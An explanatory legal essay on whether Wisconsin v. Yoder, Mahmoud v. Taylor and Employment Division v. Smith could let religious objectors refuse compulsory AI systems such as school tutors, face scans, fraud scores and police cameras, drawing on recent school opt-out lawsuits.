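# Wisconsin v. Yoder and the right to decline compulsory AI systems in public services

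## What Wisconsin v. Yoder decided and what declining an AI system would mean

In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court let Amish parents end their children's formal schooling after eighth grade, at about age 14, even though Wisconsin required attendance until 16. The Amish are a Christian people who trace their church to the Swiss Anabaptists of the sixteenth century, live mostly by farming, and keep apart from the society around them. The Court held that one or two more years of school would gravely endanger their religion, and that Wisconsin had not given a strong enough reason to require them. The parents won an exemption from a rule that still binds everyone else.

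Schools, benefit offices and police forces can now use AI systems in their dealings with people, and some people do not want to deal with one. An AI system is compulsory if a person dealing with the state must use it or submit to it, or if officials apply it without the person's choice. If Yoder let a religious community refuse two years of high school, perhaps a believer could refuse an AI tutor or a face scan. No American court is known to have ruled on such a religious claim against a public service, so anyone who wants an answer has to argue from older cases, above all Yoder. The details of that case matter a good deal, including how little the Amish asked of the state.

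### The case

Jonas Yoder and Wallace Miller belonged to the Old Order Amish, and Adin Yutzy to the Conservative Amish Mennonite Church. All three lived in Green County, Wisconsin. Frieda Yoder and Barbara Miller, both 15, and Vernon Yutzy, 14, had finished eighth grade at public school, and their fathers declined to keep sending them to school. After the school district's administrator filed a complaint, the county court convicted the three men and fined them $5 each, the minimum penalty. The maximum was a $50 fine and three months in jail.

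Before the trial, their lawyer sought a settlement by writing to the State Superintendent of Public Instruction and suggesting that Wisconsin accept a plan like one already running in Pennsylvania. There, Amish children of high school age spent three hours a week in an Amish vocational school, where an Amish teacher taught them English, mathematics, health and social studies. For the rest of the week they did farm and household work under their parents' supervision and kept a journal of it. Wisconsin law allowed instruction outside school if the superintendent found it substantially equivalent to what the schools offered. The superintendent refused the plan because it did not meet that standard in the superintendent's view.

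The trial judge agreed that the attendance law interfered with the fathers' sincere religious practice but thought the law was reasonable and convicted them. A second court affirmed the convictions, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court reversed them. The state appealed, and in May 1972 the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the fathers. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for six of the seven justices who took part. The seventh, William O. Douglas, dissented in part because nobody had asked two of the three children what they wanted.

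The evidence strongly favored the fathers. They called scholars of religion and education, including John Hostetler, an expert on Amish society, and the education expert Donald Erickson. Wisconsin did not contradict the scholars' testimony. It conceded that the fathers were sincere and did not dispute their account of what their faith required. It argued only that schooling to 16 was important enough to override even an established religious practice.

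### The legal tests

The fathers relied on the Free Exercise Clause, the part of the First Amendment that bars government from prohibiting the free exercise of religion. The text mentions only Congress, but the Fourteenth Amendment extends the limit to the states. A court weighs the state's reasons only after the person invoking the clause shows a burden, meaning an interference with religious practice. How closely the court examines those reasons varies. The easiest test for a law to pass is rational basis review, which requires only that the law be a reasonable way to pursue a legitimate aim. The hardest is strict scrutiny, which requires that the law serve an interest of the highest order by narrowly tailored means.

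Both standards appear in the opinion, though Burger never used the labels. He wrote that when parents assert only a general interest in their children's upbringing, a state may impose reasonable requirements, including school to age 16. When parents also make a religious claim as strong as the Amish one, "only those interests of the highest order and those not otherwise served" can outweigh it. Burger applied this stricter standard even though Wisconsin's law treated every family alike. The Court largely ended that approach for later objectors in *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990).

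The legal test a court applies can settle a case before the court considers the facts. *These Parents Want to Opt Their Kids Out of Ed Tech* (Walsh, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which seven families want their children excused from using school computers in Lower Merion, a district outside Philadelphia. Their lawyer, Andrew Liddell, argues that a fundamental right is at stake, so he asks what compelling interest the district has in putting children in front of screens all day. David Rubin, a lawyer whose firm represents 115 New Jersey districts, expects a court to uphold a school board's policy unless it violates a specific law or fails to rationally serve a legitimate interest. The district would have to justify its laptops much more fully under Liddell's test than under Rubin's.

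### How the Court reasoned

Burger first considered whether the fathers' objection was religious. He wrote that a way of life, however admirable, does not exempt people from reasonable regulation if its grounds are purely secular. His example was Henry David Thoreau, who rejected the values of his time and withdrew to Walden Pond. Thoreau's choice was "philosophical and personal rather than religious", and the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution's religion clauses do not protect such a choice. Burger reasoned that a society could not function if each person set his own standards of conduct in matters where everyone else has an important stake. The Amish qualified because they based their separateness on scripture (Paul's instruction to the Romans not to conform to this world) and shared it as an organized group.

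This part of the opinion would exclude many objections to AI. A father might think a chatbot will make his daughter lazy, and a woman might distrust face recognition because it makes mistakes. Both may well be right, but under Burger's reasoning their objections are like Thoreau's, philosophical and personal rather than religious, so the Religion Clauses would not protect them.

The belief had to be religious, but Burger also asked whether Amish faith and Amish life were inseparable, as the fathers said. Experts testified that the religion governs nearly everything its members do, through detailed church rules called the Ordnung. Members gave up telephones, cars, radios and television, and they had kept to the fundamentals of this life for almost three hundred years. High school conflicted with this way of life in two ways. It rewarded competition, intellectual distinction and worldly success,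 while the Amish prized manual work and the welfare of the community. It also took children away from home in adolescence, when they were supposed to learn adult work and prepare for baptism. The Amish had no general objection to the first eight grades, since a child needs to be able to read the Bible, run a farm and deal with outsiders.

Wisconsin's law burdened the fathers' religion by forcing them, under threat of criminal punishment, "to perform acts undeniably at odds with fundamental tenets of their religious beliefs", namely sending their children to school. A father could not both obey the law and keep his religion, which is why Burger called the law's effect inescapable as well as severe. Claims about AI will often be weaker on this point, because officials can run some systems without requiring the person to do anything.

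Burger relied on what he called an objective danger, which he saw in the future of the community, rather than on the fathers' own sense of violation. Hostetler had testified that compulsory high school would ultimately destroy the Old Order Amish church community as it existed in the United States. The Amish would have to assimilate or move somewhere more tolerant. Burger added in a footnote that the arrangements some states had reached with the Amish did not resolve the problem, because the forced migration of religious minorities was one of the evils behind the religion clauses.

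In the part of the opinion about Wisconsin's interests, the Court's method matters more than its conclusion. Wisconsin argued that compulsory education prepares citizens to take part in democratic politics and makes people self-reliant. The Court accepted both reasons. It then asked what the state would lose by excusing these Amish children from the schooling at issue, rather than whether education in general is important enough to override religion. The narrower question is much harder for a state to answer well.

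The evidence suggested that Wisconsin would lose very little by exempting the Amish, because they were already pursuing the same ends by their own means. After eighth grade their children went on learning farm and household work from adults who did it. Erickson called this an ideal system for preparing them for Amish life, and perhaps better than what most schools manage. Hostetler cited a study indicating that Amish eighth graders did about as well as others in basic skills. Nobody could name an Amish person in Green County who had committed a crime, drawn public assistance or been out of work. Congress had already excused groups like the Amish from Social Security taxes, which Burger took as recognition of their self-sufficiency. The extra schooling offered at best a speculative gain, given that the Amish had lived this way in America for two centuries.

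It also helped the Amish that they wanted to skip only one year of compulsory school, or at most two. Wisconsin had treated an eighth-grade education as sufficient until 1933, and at least six states still did in 1972. Wisconsin's earlier standard made it harder for the state to argue that the additional schooling was indispensable.

Finally, the Court saw no harm to anyone. Parents lose their claim, even a religious one, if their decision will endanger a child's health or safety or may place significant burdens on society. Wisconsin's best argument was that some children would leave the Amish and be unprepared for any other life. Burger called this highly speculative and said the record contained no specific evidence of how many left. This is the weakest passage in the opinion. Justice Byron White, who voted with Burger, read the same record and found evidence that many children leave the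 faith when they come of age.

### How far the decision was meant to reach

Burger listed these findings together without saying which were essential: the sincerity, the long history, the bond between faith and daily life, the danger to the community, and the adequacy of what the Amish offered in place of school. He called this a showing "that probably few other religious groups or sects could make". He warned that courts are not school boards and should be very cautious when someone asks for a religious exemption from a general educational rule. He also ruled out groups claiming to have recently found a more enlightened way to raise children for modern life. That last remark brings to mind people who object to a technology only a few years old, although a new technology can conflict with an old belief.

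The exemption was also less complete than is often assumed. The U.S. Supreme Court left Wisconsin free to set reasonable standards for Amish children's vocational training, and Burger saw no reason why the state and the Amish could not now reach an agreement. The plan the superintendent had rejected before trial was the obvious model.

White wrote separately, joined by Justices Brennan and Stewart. The three made up half of Burger's majority, so their reservations are a fair guide to how far it would have gone. White thought the question close. He wrote that it would have been "a very different case" if the Amish had refused all schooling or refused to comply with any of the state's educational standards. But the children had completed eight years of school and could read, write and count, so most of Wisconsin's legitimate aims had already been met.

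White was more sympathetic to the state's side than Burger was. He wrote that some Amish children might want to become nuclear physicists, ballet dancers or computer programmers, and that a state may properly try to keep those careers open to them. In a footnote, he added that the Amish practice posed no substantial threat to public safety, peace or order, and that the analysis would have been substantially different if it had. A police department defending a camera system would start from that footnote. White also conceded that such an exemption leads officials to examine closely, and perhaps repeatedly, what a religion demands. He accepted this because he saw no other way to protect the Amish.

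### Four ways of meeting an AI system

Wisconsin made one simple demand, that parents send their children to school until age 16. Demands that involve AI vary more in what they require a person to do.

Sometimes a person has to use the system directly, as when a teacher sets the week's mathematics practice on an AI tutor and the pupil has to type answers and read its replies. This situation is the most like the Amish case, since there is an act to perform and someone who may refuse to perform it. The pressure to use AI can also start with a company rather than an official. According to the Associated Press' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026), Google announced in November 2026 that students using its classroom software could not reach its search engine unless their school system also opted in to AI. The parents who then sued Google say Chromebooks, the low-cost laptops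 that run its software, are in about 80% of American classrooms. A district can push back, as Los Angeles did by switching off the AI summaries in searches on school devices. But a smaller district that has built its lessons around Google's products might end up requiring pupils to use AI without anyone on its school board deciding to.

Sometimes a person has to submit to the system. Suppose a benefits office will not release a payment until the claimant looks into a camera and software matches her face to the photograph on her identity card. She does not operate the software or learn anything from it, but she has to present herself and hold still. She can refuse, though she would lose the payment. A believer who thinks it wrong to let a machine read her face would have a specific act to object to.

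Officials can also judge a person with a system that the person doesn't see. Suppose the same office runs every claim through a program that estimates the likelihood of fraud, and sends the highest-scoring claims to an investigator. The claimant fills in the same form she filled in ten years ago and may never learn that the score exists. Lawyers would call this an internal procedure, meaning something the agency does with its own records and tools without requiring the claimant to do anything. If she objects, she is objecting to what other people do with her file, and it is not obvious what she could refuse.

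Police can also use AI systems to watch people in public. For example, a camera above a shopping street can compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted suspects. These people haven't applied for anything and may not know the camera is there. They could avoid it by taking another street or staying home.

Only the first two of these involve the kind of compelled act that Burger described. This does not rule out claims about fraud scores and street cameras, but those claimants would need to explain the burden differently.

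An employer has already made this kind of distinction. Mollman (2026), in *Can you get a religious exemption from using AI at work?*, reported on David Durman, a research administrator at the University of Kentucky who asked to be excused from using AI because of his humanist beliefs. Durman accepts autocorrect but objects to generative AI because people hand over to it some of the thinking and deciding he believes they should do themselves. In September 2026 the university granted him an accommodation, a change to a rule or duty made to fit someone's religious practice. He does not have to use AI personally in his work, but he may still have to attend meetings that involve it, work with colleagues who use it, and submit documents through websites that run on it.

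The Kentucky case is encouraging for objectors, up to a point. The request took about a month, and Durman told a reporter it had been very straightforward. But he made it before anyone had required him to use AI, and no court was involved. The university acted under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers people at work but not pupils, claimants or pedestrians. The agency that enforces Title VII also interprets "religion" broadly enough to include sincere ethical and moral beliefs. In a court that followed Burger's opinion strictly, a humanist with the same convictions would have to distinguish them from Thoreau's, which Burger considered philosophical rather than religious.

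In practice the four situations overlap, especially in schools. WHYY's *Some Lower Merion parents don’t want their kids to use tech*, a report from the Philadelphia public broadcaster, quotes a second grader, Lillian Keshet, who told the school board that Google Docs, a word processor with an AI system built in, keeps giving her suggestions about what to write. The district was also considering software to monitor students in class, so the laptop a child works on would also be used to monitor her. (In 2010 the district paid $610,000 to settle two students' claims that it had spied on them through their laptop webcams.) A parent who wants an exemption from "AI" in such a classroom would have to say which of these uses the family's religion forbids.

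### Leaving a service and asking for it by other means

The Amish differ from most people who object to AI in another way, which may matter more than the kind of system. They left the school system after eighth grade and wanted nothing from Wisconsin's high schools, not even a separate class or a special teacher. Their own community took over the children's education and bore any costs. Even their lawyer's proposed compromise would have put an Amish teacher in an Amish school. Wisconsin could therefore grant everything the fathers asked for without taking any action. Douglas cited a 1968 survey that counted only 256 school-age Amish children in the whole state.

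The typical objector to AI wants a human alternative, meaning the same public service delivered or decided by a person instead of an AI system. She might want a caseworker to decide on her benefit, or want her son to learn algebra from a person and a textbook.

The families in Lower Merion show what such a request looks like, although they object to laptops and tablets in general and make no religious claim. The district used to let families opt out of the devices. When Yair Lev, a cardiologist, opted out his younger son, the school gave the boy other assignments, including complicated math problems to do by hand, and he told his parents it was his favorite part of the day. The board repealed the opt-out policy in June 2026 and adopted a new policy in August. According to *Parents in Lower Merion School District Demanding Tech Opt Outs* (Jacobson, 2026), the new policy limits devices in elementary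 school and assigns no laptop or iPad before fifth grade, but does not restore the right to refuse. The families sued nine days after it was adopted. Lev says they want "a teacher-led education for our children without mandatory technology requirements". Their complaint challenges how the district teaches and says they have no wish to control what it teaches.

More than 600 people signed a petition to keep the opt-out, but the district says it cannot excuse hundreds of students from technology that the curriculum depends on, WHYY reported. Rubin, the school districts' lawyer, similarly told Walsh that someone has to devise alternative assignments for the excused students and keep them level with the rest of the class. This problem did not arise in Yoder because Frieda Yoder was not in school, so her teachers had nothing to prepare for her.

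Some of the Lower Merion families have also left the district's schools, and only three of the seven still had children there when they sued. James Hausman moved his son to a private school after the boy used his school computer for online poker and horror games. The Supreme Court has protected a parent's choice of private school since 1925, so Hausman needed the means to make the move but not a judge's permission. He and the others want the court to let their children attend public school on different terms. Rena Lindevaldsen, a law professor at Liberty University who sympathizes with them, told Walsh that the claim is novel and may go a step or two beyond anything the Supreme Court has recognized.

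Yoder would help a religious family that asked for a human alternative to an AI tutor in one respect, because the family would be seeking a smaller departure from the state's educational goals than the one the Court allowed. Their child would stay in school to 16 or beyond and learn everything on the syllabus. Justice White worried about children who never acquired the basics, and Wisconsin worried about children who left the Amish community unprepared. Neither concern applies with much force to a child who does the same algebra on paper.

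Declining an AI tutor would demand more of the state than the Amish exemption did. The Amish proved that their alternative worked by pointing to one they already ran themselves. A family that declined an AI tutor would need a teacher whom the district has to pay, or lessons that it has stopped preparing. Burger never had to decide how much a government must spend to accommodate someone's conscience, so his opinion gives later courts little guidance on that question.

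Outside schools, people can hardly do what the Amish did and withdraw from the service. Burger noted with approval that the Amish rejected public welfare in its usual modern forms. A claimant who gave up benefits to avoid a face scan or a fraud score would be following their example, but would have no income. A pedestrian filmed by a police camera is not using a service that they could withdraw from.

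## The argument that Yoder protects people who decline AI systems

The case for applying *Yoder* to AI became much stronger with the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), in which parents who wanted a public education for their children won the right to have them excused from certain lessons. No scholar or advocate is known to have applied *Mahmoud* to AI, but the opinions contain most of what the argument needs.

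### The storybooks

In the 2022–23 school year, the school board in Montgomery County, Maryland, added five storybooks with gay and transgender characters to the English curriculum for kindergarten through fifth grade. In *Prince & Knight*, a prince falls for a knight and marries him while the kingdom cheers. In *Uncle Bobby's Wedding*, a girl's favorite uncle marries his boyfriend. The board also gave teachers suggested replies to students. If a child said that a character couldn't be a boy if he was born a girl, the teacher could reply, "That comment is hurtful."

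At first the schools told parents when the books would be used and let their children sit out. In March 2023 the board withdrew that option. An official said that schools could not handle the growing number of requests without disrupting classes, and that letting some children leave would expose others to stigma. More than 1,000 parents signed a petition to restore the opt-outs. Three couples, among them Muslims, Catholics and a Ukrainian Orthodox mother, sued under the Free Exercise Clause. Two of the couples moved their sons to private school.

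The parents lost twice in the lower courts. The trial judge treated Yoder as specific to the unique beliefs of the Amish, and the appeals court saw no evidence that the books had pressured anyone to change their views or act against their faith. In June 2025 the Supreme Court reversed, six to three. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that the parents were likely to win. While the case continued, the board had to warn them before using the books and let their children leave. The board settled in February 2026, agreeing to pay damages, give notice, allow opt-outs and remain under court supervision, according to *Montgomery County forced to pay religious families $1.5 million*, an account on the website of the parents' rights group Moms for Liberty.

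### What the majority made of Yoder

Chief Justice Burger wrote in Yoder that few other religious groups could make the showing the Amish had made. School districts could rely on that sentence for decades, but Alito greatly weakened it by reading it as a remark about the Amish request to leave conventional schooling altogether after a certain age. Parents who object to a single requirement ask for less, so those of other faiths may well be able to make the showing required of them. Alito wrote that Yoder could not be "breezily dismissed as a special exception granted to one particular religious minority."

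Alito also reasoned that a school can burden parents' religion without forcing their children to perform any particular act. He contrasted Yoder with a 1943 case in which West Virginia expelled Jehovah's Witness children who would not salute the flag. Amish teenagers would not have had to recite anything in high school, but the school environment could have weakened their faith. On this reading, a school burdens the parents' religion if it "substantially interferes" with a child's religious development, or if it poses "a very real threat of undermining" the beliefs and practices the parents want to instill. Judges have to consider the particular belief, the particular requirement and the child's age. They also ask whether the school presents the material neutrally or in a way that is hostile to religious views and presses children to conform.

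Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought this misread Yoder. Wisconsin had compelled Amish parents to do something their religion forbade, and she saw no such compulsion in reading a child a story. A 1988 decision also supported her. In that case, the Court rejected a claim by Native Americans against a road through land they held sacred, and said that Wisconsin's law would have been constitutional, whatever its impact on the Amish, if it had not been coercive. Her account of the earlier cases is hard to fault, but six justices rejected it, and lower courts have to follow the majority.

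*Mahmoud* helps objectors to AI most through its rule about which test applies. Since *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), government has usually been free to burden religion through a neutral and generally applicable law. Such a law does not target religion, favor comparable secular conduct, or leave exemptions to officials' discretion. A rule that every pupil must use the same software would normally qualify. But *Smith* had described *Yoder* as an exception, and under Alito's opinion in *Mahmoud*, a court applies strict scrutiny to any burden "of the same character as that imposed in *Yoder*," whether or not the law is neutral and generally applicable.

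It is less clear why *Yoder* is an exception. In *Smith*, the Court said that *Yoder* had combined the Free Exercise Clause with parents' right to direct their children's education, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Free Exercise of Religion at School*. Lawyers call this a hybrid-rights claim. Alito declined to decide whether the storybook case was one, and said it was enough that the burden was the same as in *Yoder*. Goos (2026) argues in *The New Frontier of Free Exercise* that the Court nevertheless created a new hybrid-rights test. Whether an objector needs both rights hardly matters to a parent, who has both, but it could matter a great deal to an adult who objects to AI on their own behalf and so can't rely on the parental right.

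### Beyond the curriculum

The U.S. Supreme Court's March 2026 decision in *Mirabelli v. Bonta* is hard to reconcile with the ACLU of Southern California's reading of *Mahmoud* as only a right to opt out of classroom instruction. California's policies barred schools from telling parents, without the child's consent, that the child was living as another gender at school. They also required staff to use the child's chosen name and pronouns regardless of the parents' wishes. One couple learned what was happening from a doctor after their daughter had attempted suicide.

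California's policies were not part of a lesson, so the Ninth Circuit had set Mahmoud aside as a narrow decision about "curricular requirements." The Supreme Court disagreed and let a trial judge's order against the policies take effect for the parents while California appealed. It said the policies probably interfered with the parents' religious guidance of their children even more than the storybooks in Mahmoud had, so strict scrutiny probably applied. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, added that the Ninth Circuit had "significantly misunderstood" Mahmoud.

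Mirabelli widens the range of AI systems that parents could challenge. Suppose a school gives every pupil a wellbeing chatbot that discusses their troubles and keeps the conversations from their parents. Under the ACLU's reading, Mahmoud would not apply because the chatbot teaches no subject, but after Mirabelli a religious parent would have a serious claim. A secular parent might have one too, because the Court also relied on the Fourteenth Amendment's Due Process Clause, from which it has long derived a parent's right to direct a child's upbringing. The Court said this right includes a right not to be shut out of decisions about a child's mental health.

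The ruling is provisional, made on the Court's emergency docket without oral argument. Kagan wrote in dissent that courts had only begun to consider what *Mahmoud* means and how far it reaches. Keaveney (2026) concludes in a law review case note, *Supreme Court Holds Schools Likely Required to Inform Parents*, that the order has created still more uncertainty about both constitutional provisions. Hiding a child's gender transition from her parents is also much more serious than assigning her software.

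### From storybooks to AI

The argument for extending Yoder to AI begins with the influence these systems can have on children. Alito stressed that young children trust their teachers and tend to accept the moral messages in their lessons. A conversational tutor is in a similar position because it explains, corrects and encourages one child at a time with the school's authority behind it, and it may spend longer with her each day than any teacher can. If five picture books can threaten a religious upbringing, a system that talks to a child every day can too.

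Some families would object to the tutor regardless of what it said. A community that keeps certain machines out of daily life for religious reasons teaches that restraint by practicing it, and a child who has taken every difficulty to a chatbot since she was six has learned the opposite habit. Mahmoud's test refers to practices as well as beliefs, so it can accommodate this objection. Yoder fits even better because the Amish objected to high school as a whole rather than to particular lessons.

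Justice Clarence Thomas, who joined the majority and wrote separately, would go furthest in this direction. He took Burger's point that compulsory high school was fairly recent and applied it to Montgomery County's storybooks, which were all less than ten years old. Sotomayor objected that judging a subject by its age could stop schools from teaching computer literacy, robotics and film studies. Thomas answered that a compulsory curriculum focused on modern worldly society may violate religious freedom however useful it is. No other justice joined his opinion, but a lawyer for a family that rejects AI tutors would quote it, because earlier generations learned to read without them.

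The district would probably reply that the family can go elsewhere. Alito rejected that answer in Mahmoud, writing that public education is a public benefit and that government may not make it depend on parents' willingness to accept a burden on their religion. Maryland also requires children to attend school, many private elementary schools in the county cost $10,000 a year or more, and parents who pay for one still pay taxes for the public schools. Alito's reasoning removes one obstacle to using Yoder for AI, which is that the Amish wanted to leave school while most objectors to AI want to stay.

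*Mahmoud* removes only part of the obstacle. The U.S. Supreme Court ordered Montgomery County to notify parents and excuse their children from the stories, but did not order it to teach the children anything in their place. A child excused from an AI tutor may miss arithmetic, which is a greater loss than missing one reading of *Prince & Knight*, and *Mahmoud* leaves open whether the district must then provide a human teacher.

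### A tutor that answers moral questions

Suppose a district requires every pupil from third grade up to spend 40 minutes a day with an AI tutor. The tutor is meant to teach reading and arithmetic, but children can ask it anything. An eight-year-old girl asks whether her aunt is allowed to marry a woman, and it replies that two people who love each other can get married. Her parents, devout Muslims, ask the school to excuse her from using the tutor, and the school refuses.

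This is about as strong as a claim against classroom AI could be. The tutor's reply is nearly the answer that Montgomery County suggested to its teachers, and it contradicts a specific belief the parents hold. The girl is young and must use the system. A court that followed Mahmoud would probably find a burden of the same character as Yoder's. It would then not matter that the district requires the tutor for everyone.

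Under strict scrutiny, the district would have to show that it could not excuse this girl without sacrificing an interest of the highest order. It would say the tutor helps children learn. Whether it does is a separate dispute, but even if it does, the district would struggle if it already excuses other pupils. Alito used Montgomery County's arrangements for other pupils as evidence that opt-outs were workable. The lawyer David Rubin told Walsh that the school districts his firm represents refuse broad opt-outs from technology but may change the requirements for a child whose special education plan calls for it.

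Unlike a storybook, though, a tutor has no fixed text. Tomorrow it might tell the same girl that people disagree about marriage and that she should ask her parents. A court therefore can't review everything the tutor will say in the way the justices could read all five storybooks. The appeals court in Mahmoud had wanted evidence of how teachers were using the books, and Alito replied that the parents could rely on the board's own instructions. The girl's parents would therefore want to see the instructions that the district or its supplier had written for the tutor. If the tutor is instructed to give its own answers to moral questions, the parents have most of what they need. If it is instructed to refer such questions to the family, the presentation is close to neutral and the claim is much weaker.

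It is also difficult to give parents notice, because a school can't predict what their daughter will ask the tutor in the way it can announce a reading of *Prince & Knight*. The parents would argue that only a complete exemption protects her. The district would offer a version of the tutor that refuses moral questions, and a judge might well think that was enough.

### Changing one fact at a time

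If the tutor taught only arithmetic, the Muslim parents would have nothing left to object to, since arithmetic doesn't conflict with their faith. Only a family whose religion restricts the technology itself would still have a claim, and it would need evidence that 40 minutes a day of machine-led arithmetic threatens its way of life. The Amish had such evidence about high school, but not about the lower grades, which they accepted. A family that allows a computer at home would find the case very hard to make.

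Suppose instead that the girl's teacher gives all the lessons and uses AI only to grade. The girl writes her essay by hand and never deals with the system. The district could argue that grading is its own internal procedure, citing *Bowen v. Roy* (1986), in which the Supreme Court let the government use a child's Social Security number over her father's religious objection. Alito held that *Bowen* did not help Montgomery County because schools deal with children directly and coercively. But software that marks essays after class is more like the government's filing cabinets mentioned in *Bowen* than a storybook is. The parents' claim would be stronger if the software took points off an essay for defending their view of marriage, because the grade would pressure their daughter to conform.

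The claim is weakest if the system only takes attendance, for example by recognizing pupils' faces at the door. Such a system doesn't teach or advise pupils, so it seems unlikely to interfere with their religious development. A family might still believe that letting a machine scan a face is a sin. That objection is serious, but it is closer to the refusal to salute the flag than to *Yoder*, and the "same character" rule might not cover it. *Miller v. McDonald*, a dispute over vaccination rules for Amish schoolchildren in New York, raises a similar question about requirements that involve no teaching.

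Adults who object for themselves lose most of what Mahmoud offers the parents of a pupil. A benefits office, for example, might require claimants to talk every day to an AI coach about looking for work and running a household. Like the tutor, the coach gives advice and is meant to form habits, and since *Sherbert v. Verner* (1963), an unemployment case, there have been limits on making people choose between their religion and a benefit. But Mahmoud protects parents raising children. If Goos is right that this protection depends on a combination of two rights, a claimant who objects for herself has only one of them. A person scanned by a police camera in the street has an even weaker claim under Mahmoud, because nobody is teaching or advising them.

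### Whether schools could manage the opt-outs

Sotomayor wrote that the United States has more than 370 religious groups, and she predicted chaos as schools tried to guess in advance which of them might object to which lesson. Parents had already gone to court over yoga, evolution, stories about wizards, and material about women with achievements outside the home. Teachers would have to track each child's exemptions, rewrite homework and exams, and find someone to supervise the children who left the room. She expected some districts to drop any material likely to cause trouble.

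Alito answered that the board had created its own difficulties. It allowed opt-outs from sex education, which it taught as a separate unit, and it could have organized the storybooks the same way. About a quarter of the county's elementary pupils were learning English, and many schools took such pupils out of regular classes to teach them separately. He reasoned that if a curriculum burdens so many families that large numbers want to opt out, the board can't use those numbers as an excuse. He added that several states, including Pennsylvania, allow broad opt-outs without widespread consequences.

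His reply is a problem for a district that builds all its teaching around AI. Lower Merion refused opt-outs from school computers on the grounds that too many pupils would need excusing. Montgomery County made a very similar argument about its storybooks and lost. Thomas wrote more bluntly that a board can't protect itself by weaving objectionable material through everything it teaches. A district would be safer if it confined its AI tutor to one subject and kept a paper version of the work.

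Still, Sotomayor's worry applies more strongly to AI than it did to the storybooks. Alito's remedy was to gather the disputed material into a unit that children could skip. A district can do that with five books, but it is much harder with a tool that pupils use in every subject and that does some of the teaching. In their paper *Mahmoud v. Taylor*, Katskee and Lupu (2026) studied the opt-out rules that Montgomery County adopted after the decision, using data from the first half of the 2025–26 school year. They warn that policies like these may disrupt public education and in some cases change its content considerably.

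### Who is making the argument

Lawyers have been quick to use Mahmoud, mostly in disputes like the original one. In December 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2025) ordered schools in Lexington to let a Christian father review materials and opt his kindergartner out of lessons that violated his beliefs. The judge found that Mahmoud clearly controlled the case but described the question as a narrow one about this plaintiff and these defendants. In *Religious parents sue California school district for defying Supreme Court*, Becket, the religious liberty firm that won Mahmoud, announced a suit over lessons on sexuality and gender in Sunnyvale, California. A complaint against a Washington State school district, published in September by Alliance Defending Freedom (2026), cites Mahmoud and Mirabelli together for a parent's right to notice and an opt-out.

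The Lower Merion suit comes closest to involving AI, but it makes no religious claim. The families assert a constitutional right to choose what their children are exposed to online, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Their lawyer, Andrew Liddell, mentioned chatbots to Walsh only in passing, in a list of things pupils do on school computers instead of working. The families have asked for an order letting them opt out while the case continues, according to FOX 29's *Clearly an issue of privacy*, and in early September 2026 it was unclear when the judge would rule. Because the families rely on due process alone, they cannot use the Free Exercise Clause's "same character" rule. A family with a religious objection to a compulsory AI tutor could use it, but no such family is known to have sued.

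## The argument that general laws bind religious objectors too

A government lawyer defending a compulsory AI system would begin with the rule that religious people have to obey the same laws as everyone else. *Mahmoud* left that rule in place, with *Yoder* as an exception, and supporters of the rule want courts to keep the exception small. They argue that almost any law will offend somebody's faith, and that an AI system serving a whole population should bind objectors just as taxes and vaccination rules do.

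### Peyote and the ordinary rule

*Employment Division v. Smith* (1990) began in Oregon, where Alfred Smith and Galen Black worked for a private drug rehabilitation organization. Both belonged to the Native American Church, whose members take peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, as a sacrament. Their employer fired them for taking peyote at a church ceremony. The state then refused them unemployment benefits because they had lost their jobs through misconduct. Possessing peyote was a crime in Oregon, and the law made no exception for worship.

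Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five justices, upheld the refusal. He held that the Free Exercise Clause does not excuse anyone from a neutral and generally applicable law, even if the law forbids what their religion requires. Oregon banned peyote for everyone, whatever their reason for taking it, so the two men lost. Courts now apply only rational basis review to such laws, and most laws pass it. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed that Oregon should win but wanted to keep the stricter test. Three other justices would have ruled for Smith and Black.

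Scalia warned that if every law that burdened someone's religion had to survive strict scrutiny, courts would face demands for exemptions from "civic obligations of almost every conceivable kind", from military service and taxes to vaccination. He called this "courting anarchy". He accepted that small religions would often fail to win exemptions from legislatures, but he preferred that to letting each person's conscience override the law.

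The worry about granting exemptions applies strongly to AI because agencies can use it in almost everything they do. A court that excused one believer from a face scan might next hear from people who object to chatbots, fraud scores or translation software, and it would have to decide which of them were sincere. But AI's wide use also helps the objectors' case, because a person who believes all AI is wrong might eventually be unable to deal with the state at all, whereas Smith and Black could have obeyed Oregon's law by giving up peyote.

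Scalia set *Yoder* apart as a hybrid-rights claim, in which people invoke the Free Exercise Clause "in conjunction with other constitutional protections", such as free speech or parental rights. Smith and Black made only a free exercise claim.

Scalia's explanation fits *Yoder* poorly. If the parental right is weak by itself, as Burger had said, and so is a religious claim under *Smith*, it is hard to see why the two together should trigger strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a law to pass. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, noted in *Miller v. McDonald* (2026) that it has declined to treat Scalia's remark as a separate route to strict scrutiny. An adult in those states who objects to a face scan is therefore unlikely to gain much by adding a privacy claim to a religious one.

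### An Amish employer's taxes

*United States v. Lee* (1982) predates *Smith*, and the government won it under a stricter test, so the case would still matter if the Supreme Court overruled *Smith*. Edwin Lee, an Amish farmer and carpenter in Pennsylvania, employed several other Amish men. Because the Amish believe they must look after their own elderly and needy, he did not withhold Social Security taxes from their wages or pay the employer's share. The Internal Revenue Service said he owed more than $27,000. Congress had exempted the Amish from these taxes only if they were self-employed, so the exemption did not cover him.

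Burger, who wrote *Yoder*, also wrote the opinion in *United States v. Lee*. He accepted that paying Social Security tax violated Lee's faith but ruled against him. Social Security depends on compulsory contributions nationwide, and Burger thought it could hardly function with "myriad exceptions" for a wide variety of beliefs. He saw no principled difference between Lee's objection and that of a pacifist who refuses to pay the share of income tax that funds the military. He added that Lee had chosen to go into business, and that excusing him would impose his religion on his employees.

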